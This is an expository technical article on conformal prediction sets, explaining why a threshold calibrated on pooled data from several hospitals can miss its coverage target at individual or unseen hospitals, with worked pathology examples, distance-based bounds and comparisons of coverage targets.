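# Coverage guarantees for classifiers on unseen domains: why pooled conformal calibration can fail under distribution shift

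## Prediction sets, conformal calibration and domains

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to a scanned tissue slide. Most classifiers return one label, but a set-valued classifier returns a set of plausible labels, called the prediction set, which may hold one label for a clear slide and several for a doubtful one. Conformal calibration is a statistical procedure that uses labeled examples to choose a cut-off for including labels, so that the prediction set contains the true label at a rate the user picks in advance, say 90%. It assumes very little about the model or the data, except that new inputs come from the same source as these examples. Hospitals, cameras and regions differ, so prediction sets based on a cut-off computed from a mixture of them can contain the true label well under 90% of the time in one of them or in a new one.

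Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, judge a set-valued classifier by its average coverage and its set size. Average coverage (also called marginal coverage) is the share of inputs in a population whose prediction set contains the true label. Set size is the average number of labels in the prediction set, and higher coverage generally requires larger sets. Each input has exactly one true label, so a set with two diagnoses means that the classifier cannot rule out either, not that the patient has both.

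High coverage is easy to achieve on its own. A classifier that returns every possible diagnosis for every slide has 100% coverage, but the pathologist learns nothing from it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a baseline that achieves exactly 90% coverage without using the input, by returning every label with probability 0.9 and the empty set with probability 0.1. A coverage figure therefore means little without the set size.

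### Split conformal calibration

Papadopoulos and colleagues described the most widely used form of the procedure, split conformal prediction, in 2002. The name comes from splitting the labeled data into one part for fitting the model and another part, the calibration data, for computing the cut-off. Write n for the number of calibration examples and α for the error rate the user will accept, so that α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage. The steps are:

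1. Fit a model on the part of the data reserved for fitting.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number for how badly the label y fits the input x. Higher is worse. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with one minus the model's probability for the label.
3. Compute the score of each calibration example at its true label.
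4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and put into the prediction set each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a laboratory has 19 calibration slides and wants 90% coverage. Then (1−α)(n+1) = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Say the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23, 0.28, 0.33, 0.39, 0.46, 0.54, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91. The threshold is 0.72, so a label enters the prediction set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.28.

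For a new slide, the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to benign tissue, 0.30 to in situ carcinoma (cancer that has not yet spread into the surrounding tissue) and 0.15 to invasive carcinoma. The scores are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85, so the prediction set contains benign and in situ. For an easier slide with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the set would contain only benign.

Using n+1 instead of n in the formula matters most when calibration data are scarce. With 20 slides, the plain 90% point of the list is the 18th score, which has a coverage of only 18/21, or about 86%, by the argument in the next part of this section. Under the formula, the threshold is the 19th score, which has a coverage of 19/21, or about 90.5%. With 8 slides, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of 8 scores, which does not exist. By convention the threshold is then infinite, and every set contains every label.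 At α = 0.1, a laboratory therefore needs at least 9 calibration slides before the sets can carry any information.

Prediction sets can also be empty. If the threshold in the example were 0.40, no label would pass for a slide with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to classes that are easy to separate relative to the coverage requested, and also to anomalous inputs that fit no class. One of their remedies is to replace each empty set with the single label an ordinary classifier would give, which cannot reduce coverage because it only adds labels.

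The coverage guarantee holds for any score, even a bad one, but a good model produces smaller sets. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case in which the scores are pure noise and the sets contain random labels, just enough of them to reach the target rate.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof is short, and much of the trouble with new hospitals comes from one step in it. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores, and let s* be the new slide's score at its true label. This score exists, but we can't identify it until we know the true label. Let k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, and assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal and that k is at most n.

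By construction, the prediction set contains the true label exactly when s* is at or below the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when s* is among the k smallest of all n+1 scores.

This is the step that uses exchangeability. If the n+1 examples are exchangeable, s* is equally likely to hold any of the n+1 ranks, so its rank is at most k with probability k/(n+1).

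Since k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up, the coverage probability k/(n+1) is at least 1−α. Rounding adds less than one to k, so coverage is also below 1−α + 1/(n+1). With 19 slides, the probability is 18/20, exactly 90%. Ties between scores can raise coverage but not lower it.

Examples are exchangeable if reordering them, calibration and new ones together, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are slides drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive, although those draws are not independent. In both cases, a new example is no more likely to have a high score than a calibration example.

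The scores must be exchangeable, so the model needs its own training data. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones. If the laboratory computed the 19 scores on slides used to train the model, those scores would tend to be too low. The new slide's score would then tend to rank near the top, and the threshold would be too strict. If the model is fitted beforehand on separate data, the laboratory applies the same fixed function to all 20 slides, so exchangeable slides give exchangeable scores.

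The 90% probability in the proof is an average over random draws of both the calibration slides and the new slide, but a laboratory usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. Its coverage over all future slides then depends on which calibration slides it happened to draw. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage, which for continuous scores is Beta(n+1−l, l), where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 19 slides at α = 0.1, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 slides, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about that size for most purposes.

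### A separate threshold for each label

Average coverage counts all patients equally, whatever their disease, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Sadinle and colleagues construct a simple example in which one class makes up 95% of the population and the other 5%. A single measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean −1 in the common class and +1 in the rare one. Among classifiers with 90% average coverage, they take the one with the smallest average set size. Their figures imply that its sets contain the true label for about 94% of the common class but only about 9% of the rare class, so if the rare class were cancer, the sets would omit cancer for about nine in ten patients who have it.

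This shows up in recall, the coverage among examples of one true label (also called class-conditional coverage). For cancer, recall is the share of cancer slides whose prediction set contains cancer. A missed diagnosis is a cancer slide whose set leaves cancer out, so the rate of missed diagnoses among cancer patients is one minus the recall for cancer. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) gives this reason for prioritizing per-label recall in disease diagnosis. It also treats a set-valued classifier as a collection of yes-or-no classifiers, each deciding whether one label belongs in the set. Low recall for any one of them is a failure even if the others do well.

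A small change to the procedure targets recall. The laboratory groups its calibration slides by true label and computes a separate threshold for each label, using only that label's scores and replacing n with the number of slides that have that label. A new slide's true label is unknown, so the classifier compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat this as a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates separately within groups that the user defines from the input, the label or both.

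The proof carries over almost unchanged. Shuffling the slides whose true label is cancer, including the new one if it is cancer, leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A new cancer slide is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the cancer slides, so recall for cancer is at least 1−α. The same holds for every other label. Average coverage is then also at least 1−α, because it is the mean of the recalls weighted by how common each label is. But average coverage of 1−α does not guarantee that recall for each label, as the example with the rare class shows.

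Calibrating each label separately requires roughly 1/α calibration examples per label. At α = 0.1, a laboratory with 500 benign slides and 8 invasive ones gets an infinite threshold for invasive carcinoma, so that diagnosis appears in every prediction set. Its recall is perfect, but its inclusion gives no information about the patient. Even with plenty of data, raising recall for a rare disease usually means listing it for many patients who do not have it, much as a single-label test trades precision for recall.

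### Domains and three kinds of shift

All of this assumes that the slides come from a single source. In practice they come from several hospitals, each with its own scanners, staining routines, patients and pathologists. A domain is one source of data with its own distribution over inputs and labels. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) writes a domain as the joint distribution P(x, y) of images x and labels y. An unseen domain is one that supplied no training or calibration data. The hospital that buys the classifier is typically an unseen domain.

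Exchangeable examples all share one distribution, so the marked step of the proof fails when a new slide comes from an unseen hospital whose slides are distributed differently. The new slide's score may tend to rank high, and the proof no longer guarantees 90% coverage. Zou and Liu (2024) make the same point about the standard proof in *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data*. Coverage may still hold, for instance if the new slides are easier to classify.

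How much of the coverage guarantee one can recover depends on which part of the distribution has changed. The joint distribution factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and each of the usual kinds of shift holds one of these factors fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of images, P(x), but not the probability of each diagnosis given the image, P(y|x). *Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023) uses this strict definition and gives the standard pathology example, a second hospital whose scanner produces different colors from the same tissue. Jahanifar and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any change in P(x), and advise expecting one in any practical pathology problem. The difference matters for a coverage guarantee. If a shade of purple appears in crowded, suspicious nuclei on one scanner and in healthy tissue on the other, P(y|x) differs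 between the hospitals for the same pixels, and the strict definition fails even though only the scanner changed.

**Label shift** changes how common each diagnosis is, P(y), but not the distribution of images within each diagnosis, P(x|y). For example, cancer might appear on half the slides at a cancer center and on 5% at a screening clinic with identical equipment. Jahanifar and colleagues call this prior shift and mention mitosis (cell division) detectors that are trained on image tiles full of dividing cells and then applied to normal whole slides, where such cells are rare.

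Under label shift, the probability of a diagnosis given the image generally changes. By Bayes' rule, the new P(y|x) is proportional to the old one times the ratio of the new label frequency to the old. An image that indicates a 50% chance of cancer at the center indicates a 5% chance at the clinic. The recall guarantees of per-label thresholds still hold. Cancer slides have the same distribution in both places, so a new cancer slide is exchangeable with the cancer slides in the calibration data. A single threshold for all labels is not guaranteed to keep its average coverage.

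Under **joint shift**, the images and the relation between images and diagnoses may both change, without restriction. For example, a hospital may have a different scanner and pathologists who use different criteria for counting mitoses. Jahanifar and colleagues describe disagreement between annotators, where two experts label the same cells differently, as a separate kind of shift. They add that the relation between images and labels can also change for reasons other than opinion. When the label is survival, patients with identical slides can fare differently because their hospitals treat them differently. The appearance of a disease can change too, for instance when one hospital sees mostly early-stage tumors and another mostly late-stage ones. Per-label thresholds give no guarantee in any of these cases because slides with the same label no longer share a distribution.

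Hospitals rarely differ in only one of these ways. Jahanifar and colleagues call their division of shifts into types a theoretical abstraction that may not always be feasible in practice. For coverage, saying that one type of shift applies is best treated as an assumption that needs to be justified for each pair of hospitals.

### Domain generalization and domain adaptation

The options for handling a shift also depend on whether the developer has data from the new hospital. In domain adaptation, some data from the new domain are available during training, with or without labels. For example, a hospital might send 200 unlabeled slides before it starts using the classifier, so the developer could at least see what its images look like. In domain generalization, no data from the new domain are available. The developer has slides from one or more known hospitals, the source domains, and the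 classifier has to work at a target hospital whose data the developer has not seen.

Jahanifar and colleagues credit Blanchard and colleagues with formally stating the problem of domain generalization. Part of the motivation was that automated cell classifiers trained on earlier patients performed poorly on new ones. Most later methods aim for accuracy on the new domain. Zou and Liu instead seek coverage of at least 1−α in every target domain within a stated collection.

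The collection of hospitals that a guarantee covers must be limited. If the new hospital could be anything, it could consist entirely of copies of a single image x with the label y, and 90% coverage there would require the set for x to include y with probability at least 0.9. The same reasoning applies to every image and label, so the classifier would have to list every diagnosis for every image, or randomly include each one with probability at least 0.9. Zou and Liu therefore dismiss a guarantee for arbitrary targets as trivial. An informative guarantee for an unseen hospital needs an assumption about how that hospital relates to the known ones.

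## Why a pooled threshold misses its target in some domains

In pooled calibration, a developer combines calibration slides from several hospitals and computes one threshold from the mixture, or one per label. The coverage guarantee then holds only for new slides drawn from the same hospitals in the same proportions, a limit that Yang and Jin (2026) point out for multi-site data in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*. Coverage at any single hospital can be much lower than the target, and it can be lower still at a hospital that supplied no slides.

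### The mixture identity

Suppose K hospitals supply the calibration slides, and hospital k supplies a share πₖ of them. Let Fₖ(t) be the fraction of hospital k's slides whose true label scores at most t. This is hospital k's per-domain coverage at threshold t.

Drawing a slide from the mixture amounts to picking hospital k with probability πₖ and then picking one of its slides at random. The coverage of the mixture is therefore

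F(t) = π₁F₁(t) + π₂F₂(t) + … + π_K F_K(t).

Pooled coverage is the average of the per-domain coverages, weighted by each hospital's share of the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues write average coverage the same way for any finite number of groups, and note that the guarantee applies to this average, but coverage in some groups may fall below the guaranteed level.

With enough calibration data, the threshold t satisfies F(t) = 1−α almost exactly. Subtracting 1−α from both sides gives

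π₁[F₁(t) − (1−α)] + … + π_K[F_K(t) − (1−α)] = 0.

Each bracket is the difference between one hospital's coverage and the target. Since the weighted sum of these differences is zero, either every hospital is exactly on target or at least one falls short while another exceeds it. Pooled calibration constrains only the sum, so a large surplus in one hospital can offset a large deficit in another.

The identity also limits how far a hospital's coverage can fall below the target. Slides from hospital k whose prediction sets omit the true label make up πₖ(1 − Fₖ(t)) of the mixture. This share cannot exceed α, the total share of such slides across all hospitals, so Fₖ(t) ≥ 1 − α/πₖ. At α = 0.1, a hospital that supplies half of the calibration slides has coverage of at least 80%, and one that supplies a fifth has at least 50%. For a hospital that supplies a tenth or less, the identity gives no lower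 limit above zero.

The same reasoning applies to recall when each label has its own threshold. The weights are then the hospitals' shares of the calibration slides with that label, which can differ from their shares of all slides. A cancer center might supply half of the slides but 80% of the tumor slides.

### An example with three hospitals

This example uses the recall for the label "tumor", with a threshold computed from tumor slides only, and omits finite-sample corrections. The score is minus the natural logarithm of the model's probability for the label, one of the scores Zou and Liu list. Unlike one minus the probability, it can exceed 1.

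In hospital A, the scores of true tumors are uniform on [0, 1], so the model gives every tumor a probability of at least 0.37. In hospital B, they are uniform on [0, 2], so the probabilities go down to 0.14. Hospital A supplies 80% of the calibration tumors and hospital B supplies 20%.

For a threshold t between 0 and 1, recall is t in A and t/2 in B. Pooled recall is 0.8t + 0.2(t/2) = 0.9t, which reaches 90% at t = 1.0, where recall is 100% in A and 50% in B. A's surplus of 10 percentage points, weighted by 0.8, is 8 points, and B's deficit of 40 points, weighted by 0.2, is also 8 points. The developer correctly reports a pooled recall of 90%, yet at B the prediction sets leave out "tumor" for half of the patients who have one. Under the identity, a hospital that supplies a fifth of the tumors cannot have a lower recall than this when pooled recall is 90%.

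Hospital C supplied no calibration data. Its tumor scores are uniform on [0, 4], so only a quarter of them are at or below the pooled threshold of 1.0, and recall is 25%. Separate thresholds for 90% recall would be 0.9 in A, 1.8 in B and 3.6 in C.

### Four causes of low coverage

Coverage can fall short because the known domains differ in difficulty or size, because the new domain lies outside the mixture, or because the developer calibrated on the model's own training data.

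Recall differs between A and B because B's tumors are harder for this particular model. If tumor scores had the same distribution in both hospitals, recall would be 90% in both, whatever their shares. B's tumors might score high because its scanner blurs the images, or because its pathologists use different criteria for calling something a tumor. Both causes have the same effect on recall, but they may need different remedies.

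Differences in size determine how the surplus and deficit are divided. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of A and B.

| A's share of calibration tumors | Pooled threshold | Recall in A | Recall in B | Recall in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.92 | 92% | 46% | 23% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 1.60 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 20% | 1.75 | 100% | 88% | 44% |

Giving the two hospitals equal weight raises recall in B from 50% to 80%, which is still below target. Recall in B approaches 90% only as B's data comes to dominate the calibration set.

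Each hospital's share of patients also matters after deployment. Suppose the classifier is used only at A and B, with the original threshold of 1.0, but half of the tumor patients now come from B. Recall drops from 90% to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, although neither hospital has changed. Yang and Jin call a change in the proportions of known groups a subpopulation shift. Under such a shift, coverage can be anywhere between the lowest and the highest per-domain coverage.

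Adding hospitals to the pool can move each hospital's distribution further from the mixture. Zou and Liu quantify this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If each slide reveals which hospital it came from, the divergence of a hospital with share π from the mixture is log(1/π). With d equally large hospitals, this is log d, so a guarantee for all distributions within a fixed divergence of the mixture can exclude some of the hospitals that supplied the data. Zou and Liu consider this unacceptable.

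Hospital C is an example of a new domain that lies outside the mixture. At the threshold of 1.0, recall is at least 50% for any mixture of patients from A and B, but 25% for C. Half of C's tumors score above 2, higher than any tumor in A or B, so raising the threshold to the highest calibration score would increase recall in C to only 50%. The developer couldn't determine from the calibration data that C needs a threshold of 3.6. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, likewise rule out a guarantee for wholly unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

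Calibrating on training data causes low coverage even without shift. Suppose the model has partly memorized its training tumors from hospital A, so that their scores are uniform on [0, 0.5], while scores for new tumors from A are uniform on [0, 1]. The 90% threshold on the training tumors is 0.45, so recall on new tumors from A is 45%.

A developer can detect this mistake by measuring coverage on fresh slides from the same hospitals in the same proportions. A correctly computed pooled threshold gives about 90% coverage on these slides, even if individual hospitals are far off target, so a clear shortfall points to reused training data or another error in the procedure. Recalibrating on slides that were not used for training fixes the reuse problem, but it does not remove the differences between hospitals A, B and C.

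### Why a million slides from five hospitals are still five hospitals

More calibration data make the threshold more precise. For independent draws from one distribution, the formulas of Angelopoulos and colleagues imply that coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), which is 0.03 percentage points at α = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000. This precision applies only to new slides from the same distribution as the calibration slides. In the example, a million tumors from A and B would fix the threshold almost exactly at 1.0, but recall in C would still be 25%.

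Slides from one hospital share its scanner, staining routine and pathologists. Another slide from that hospital gives more information about how the model performs there, but none about how much hospitals differ. The sample size for estimating that difference is the number of hospitals.

Suppose that recall at a given threshold varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The mean recall of five randomly chosen hospitals then has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, even if the developer knows each hospital's recall exactly. With 50 hospitals, it would be 1.4 points. Increasing the number of slides per hospital from 1,000 to 200,000 reduces only the error in measuring each hospital's recall, which was already small.

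The rank argument behind conformal calibration leads to the same conclusion. If a sixth hospital is exchangeable with the first five, it has a one in six chance of being the hardest of the six (ignoring ties). The number of slides per hospital does not affect this probability. Exchangeability between hospitals is an assumption, and it would be hard to defend if, for instance, the first five were university hospitals and the sixth was a rural clinic.

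### How far coverage can fall

The mixture identity does not apply to a hospital outside the pool, but a bound based on the total variation distance does. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For distributions with densities, it is half the area between the two density curves.

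Let P be the distribution of true-label scores in the calibration data, Q their distribution in the new hospital, and d the total variation distance between P and Q. Assume that the calibration scores are independent draws from P and that the new score is an independent draw from Q. Then

coverage in the new hospital ≥ 1 − α − d.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Fix any threshold t. The scores at or below t form a set of values, so the probabilities that P and Q assign to this set differ by at most d. Coverage under Q at this threshold is therefore at least coverage under P minus d.
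2. The actual threshold is random because it depends on the calibration slides, but the new slide is independent of them. The inequality holds for every possible threshold, so it also holds on average over calibration sets.
3. For a new slide from P, the rank argument gives an average coverage of at least 1−α. Subtracting d gives the result.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the bound in this form, for one calibration distribution and one test distribution.

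In the example, the pooled tumor scores have a density of 0.9 on [0, 1] and 0.1 on [1, 2]. Hospital B has a density of 0.5 on both intervals. The area between the curves is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The distance is half of that, 0.40, so the bound gives a recall of at least 90% − 40% = 50%. Hospital C has a density of 0.25 on [0, 4]. The area is 0.65 on [0, 1], 0.15 on [1, 2] and 0.50 on [2, 4], for a total of 1.30. The distance is therefore 0.65, and the bound gives 25%. Both bounds equal the actual recall, so the distance alone can't give a better bound.

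The bound is exact here because the distributions differ most on the set of scores up to the threshold. In other cases, it can be far below the actual recall. At a hospital with very easy tumors, for example, scores might be uniform on [0, 0.5]. The pooled distribution has 45% of its scores in that range, so the distance is 0.55 and the bound guarantees only 35% recall, although the actual recall is 100%. The distance measures how much the scores changed, but not whether they went up or down. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, one cannot know in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

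The bound can be useful even when images from two domains look very different, because it depends on the distance between their scores. Suppose two scanners produce such different colors that anyone could tell their images apart. The distance between the image distributions is then 1, and a bound based on it is useless. If the model ignores color, though, the scores may still have nearly the same distribution. Barber and colleagues note that, for high-dimensional data in general, the distance between scores can never exceed the distance between the full examples and is often much smaller.

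The bound is more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for ruling one out, because computing d requires the distribution of true-label scores in the new hospital, and an unseen hospital has not supplied the labels needed to calculate them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* adds that estimating the distance is impractical without access to the densities.

### More general and tighter bounds

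Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound that lets every calibration example have its own distribution and allows the examples to depend on each other. Write R for the list of all n+1 scores, including the new one, and Rⁱ for the list after the new example and calibration example i trade places. For ordinary split conformal prediction, their result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(R, R¹) + … + d(R, Rⁿ)]/(n+1),

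where d is again the total variation distance. If the examples are exchangeable, trading places does not change the distribution of the list, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

For independent examples, d(R, Rⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration score i and the new score. The factor of two appears because swapping the two scores changes two places in the list. With dᵢ = 0.40, as for hospital B, the loss can be up to 0.64, so the general bound guarantees only 26% recall, while the simpler bound guarantees 50% when its assumptions hold.

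The general bound also suggests giving less weight to calibration examples that are unlike the new ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) restates the bound with weights for independent examples and gives the same advice. In Barber and colleagues' version, the developer chooses the weights without looking at the data. A developer about to install the classifier at B could give B's slides more weight, but for C there may be no basis for choosing. Low weights also reduce the effective number of calibration examples, and if every weight is zero, the prediction sets contain every label.

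*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces the total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions. This is an improvement because coverage depends only on sets of the form "all scores up to t". The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares the distributions on only those sets, while the total variation distance compares them on every possible set of scores. Suppose one laboratory's software rounds scores to the nearest even thousandth and another's to the nearest odd thousandth. The two sets of scores never coincide, so their total variation distance is 1, but if the scores are uniform on [0, 1] before rounding, their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.001.

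The paper constructs a case in which the total variation bound cannot guarantee 90% coverage for any choice of α, but the new bound supports a prediction interval with at least 90% coverage in the limit of large samples. Switching to the new bound makes no difference for hospitals B and C, where the cumulative distribution functions differ most at the threshold itself, by exactly 0.40 and 0.65.

### Failures in simulations and real data

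Zou and Liu (2024) ran a simulation in which the source and target domains differ only in the standard deviation of the label noise. It is a regression example, so the prediction sets are intervals, and it has a single source domain, so no domains are pooled. In both domains, the inputs have the same normal distribution, and the label is the same linear function of the input plus normal noise. Zou and Liu fitted a linear predictor on source data, used its absolute error as the score, calibrated on further source data and tested on target data. Over 1,000 runs at each of six values of α from 0.05 to 0.3, the box plots of coverage lay below the target coverage level.

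If the predictor recovers the linear function perfectly, the score is the absolute value of the noise, and the 90% threshold is 1.645 standard deviations of the source noise. Coverage in the target is then 73% if the target noise is 1.5 times as large as the source noise, 59% if it is twice as large, and above 99% if it is half as large. The simulation therefore shows that coverage can fail when labels become noisier, but it doesn't show that every change in noise lowers coverage.

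A developer could not detect this failure by comparing unlabeled inputs from the two domains, because the inputs have the same distribution in both. Zou and Liu also ran a version with two source domains whose inputs have different means. The target inputs are an equal mixture of the two, matching the pooled calibration data, and only the noise differs. Standard split conformal prediction again fell short of the target coverage. Zou and Liu correct the shortfall by raising the threshold.

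Barber and colleagues had earlier found that coverage fell below a 90% target on real data, also in regression. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate label instead of splitting the data. In one test, they used each county's demographics to predict the change in its Democratic vote between the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. They trained on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, and intervals based on least squares contained the true change in only 74% of the other 1,957 counties.

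In a test on Australian electricity data, coverage was 85.2% with the observations in their original order and 89.9% after random shuffling, which makes the observations exchangeable. The data and the method were otherwise the same, so the lost coverage came from changes over time. Similar losses occur with image and text classifiers on unseen domains.

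## Average, per-domain and worst-group coverage

Every coverage figure is an average over some group of examples, such as all patients in a hospital network, the patients of one hospital, or only that hospital's cancer patients. A user therefore has to choose which groups the coverage target applies to.

### Five coverage targets

For a fixed calibrated classifier, let cₖ be its coverage in domain k and rₖ(y) its recall for label y in that domain. The min-recall mₖ is the lowest rₖ(y) over all labels. For a new domain drawn at random from a population of domains, let c be the classifier's coverage and m its min-recall.

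| Target | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average coverage on a mixture | π₁c₁ + … + π_K c_K ≥ 1−α |
| Coverage averaged over random domains | mean of c over the population of domains ≥ 1−α |
| Coverage in every listed domain | cₖ ≥ 1−α for every k |
| Recall of every label in every listed domain | mₖ ≥ 1−α for every k |
| Share of new domains that reach the recall target | probability that m ≥ 1−α is at least 1−δ |

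Average coverage on a mixture is enough for an insurer that pays for errors across a hospital network, as long as each hospital's share of patients stays the same. A vendor that sells to many hospitals and weights them equally might prefer coverage averaged over random domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* attributes this kind of target to Dunn and colleagues (2018), and objects that a method can perform well on average but poorly on some domains.

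Coverage in every listed domain suits a hospital network whose patients may come from any member hospital. Yang and Jin call this uniform coverage and also recommend it for fairness, where groups are defined by race or gender instead of hospital. A single rule for all groups is useful there because the classifier may not be allowed to know a person's group.

Clinicians who worry about missed diagnoses need a target for recall. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* defines the loss in a domain as one minus the min-recall, which is the lowest recall of any class. Its objective is to minimize the share of new domains in which this loss reaches a chosen limit. A regulator could set a target that, at 95% of hospitals, the prediction sets include each diagnosis for at least 90% of the patients who have it.

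### Which target implies which

A domain's coverage cₖ is a weighted average of its recalls, so it is at least mₖ. If the recall target is met in every listed domain, the coverage target is therefore met in those domains too.

Average coverage of 90% does not guarantee 90% coverage within each class, so label shift can lower the average. Suppose 5% of a hospital's slides show cancer, and the prediction sets include the true label for 94% of benign slides and 14% of cancer slides. Average coverage is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%. If cancer later makes up half of the slides, average coverage drops to 54%. If coverage were at least 90% in both classes, the average would stay at or above 90% regardless of how common cancer was.

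Coverage in every listed domain also gives coverage under any mixture of those domains. Let π′₁, …, π′_K be any new weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. Since every cₖ is at least 1−α,

π′₁c₁ + … + π′_K c_K ≥ (1−α)(π′₁ + … + π′_K) = 1−α.

The developer does not need to know the new weights, so the guarantee survives any change in the hospitals' shares of patients.

Coverage under one mixture of domains does not guarantee coverage in each domain. In the earlier example with hospitals A and B, pooled recall was 90%, but recall at B was 50%. Coverage under every mixture would guarantee coverage in each domain, because one possible mixture puts all the weight on B, and the same is true for any other domain.

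In a mixture, each patient's image and diagnosis both come from the same listed hospital. A new hospital with A's scanner and B's pathologists is generally not a mixture of A and B, so coverage at A and at B does not guarantee coverage at the new hospital.

If a share 1−δ of new domains have min-recall of at least the target 1−α, coverage averaged over all new domains is at least (1−δ)(1−α), even if the remaining domains have zero coverage. For example, if 95% of domains have min-recall of at least 90%, average coverage is at least 85.5%.

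Average coverage can exceed 90% even when few domains reach 90%. If 99% of domains have 89.9% coverage and the rest have 100%, the average is just above 90%, yet only 1% of domains reach 90%. The share of domains that reach 90% doesn't distinguish a domain at 89.9% from one at zero, so a developer should report the share at several cut-offs.

### Why coverage cannot hold exactly at every input

Patients would like a guarantee for people like themselves rather than for a whole hospital. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall. Those predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if coverage for older patients is high enough to keep the average at 95%.

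The strongest remedy would be coverage of at least 1−α at every input x, for any distribution of the data. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that for continuous inputs this requires prediction intervals of infinite expected length. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version that also applies to classifiers, in which the set for every input must include each possible label with probability at least 1−α. With three diagnoses and α = 0.1, the average set size is then at least 2.7, no better than the baseline that ignores the slide.

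Their proof alters the data so slightly that the calibration set is unlikely to reveal it:

1. Choose any image x and any label y. Let P be a distribution of slides in which no single image has positive probability.
2. With a small probability ε, replace a slide from P with the image x and the label y. In the altered distribution, x has positive probability and its label is always y. Coverage at x therefore requires its set to contain y with probability at least 1−α.
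3. A calibration set of n slides contains no replacements with probability at least 1−nε, and it then looks like a calibration set from P. Under P, the set for x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1−α−nε.
4. This holds for every ε above zero, however small, so the probability under P is at least 1−α.

With 1,000 calibration slides and ε equal to one in ten million, nε is only 0.0001, so the developer cannot rule out the altered distribution. A method that works for every distribution therefore has to allow for it at every image and every label. Under assumptions about how smoothly the labels depend on the inputs, a method can achieve coverage at each input in the limit of large samples.

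Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Average coverage of 1−αδ achieves this. Errors in any one group affect at most a share αδ of the population, so the error rate within a group of share δ or more is at most αδ/δ = α. With this approach, 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% requires average coverage of 99.5%, which generally means very wide intervals. They proved that, for continuous inputs, essentially no method can do better than widening the intervals overall in this way.

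Coverage is achievable for a limited number of groups chosen in advance, such as hospitals, diagnoses or age bands, because each group can have many examples in the calibration data. Coverage within a group is still an average, so a hospital with 90% coverage could have zero coverage for a subgroup making up a tenth of its patients.

### Measuring the worst group

When there are many domains, the lowest measured coverage is a misleading guide to whether every domain reaches the target, because sampling error alone can push it well below the true coverage. With 100 test examples per domain and a true coverage of 90%, the standard error for each domain is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. If 50 domains all have a true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest measured coverage will be roughly 83%. In about one in ten evaluations of all 50 domains, it will be 80% or lower.

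The expected minimum falls further as the number of groups grows. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes this argument for worst-group accuracy in image classification, where every combination of class and visual style is a group. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds that common measures of disparity between groups exaggerate differences when groups are small, and can show a disparity even when the model performs equally well on every group. Dropping the small groups would make the measurements more stable but would exclude some already marginalized people from the evaluation.

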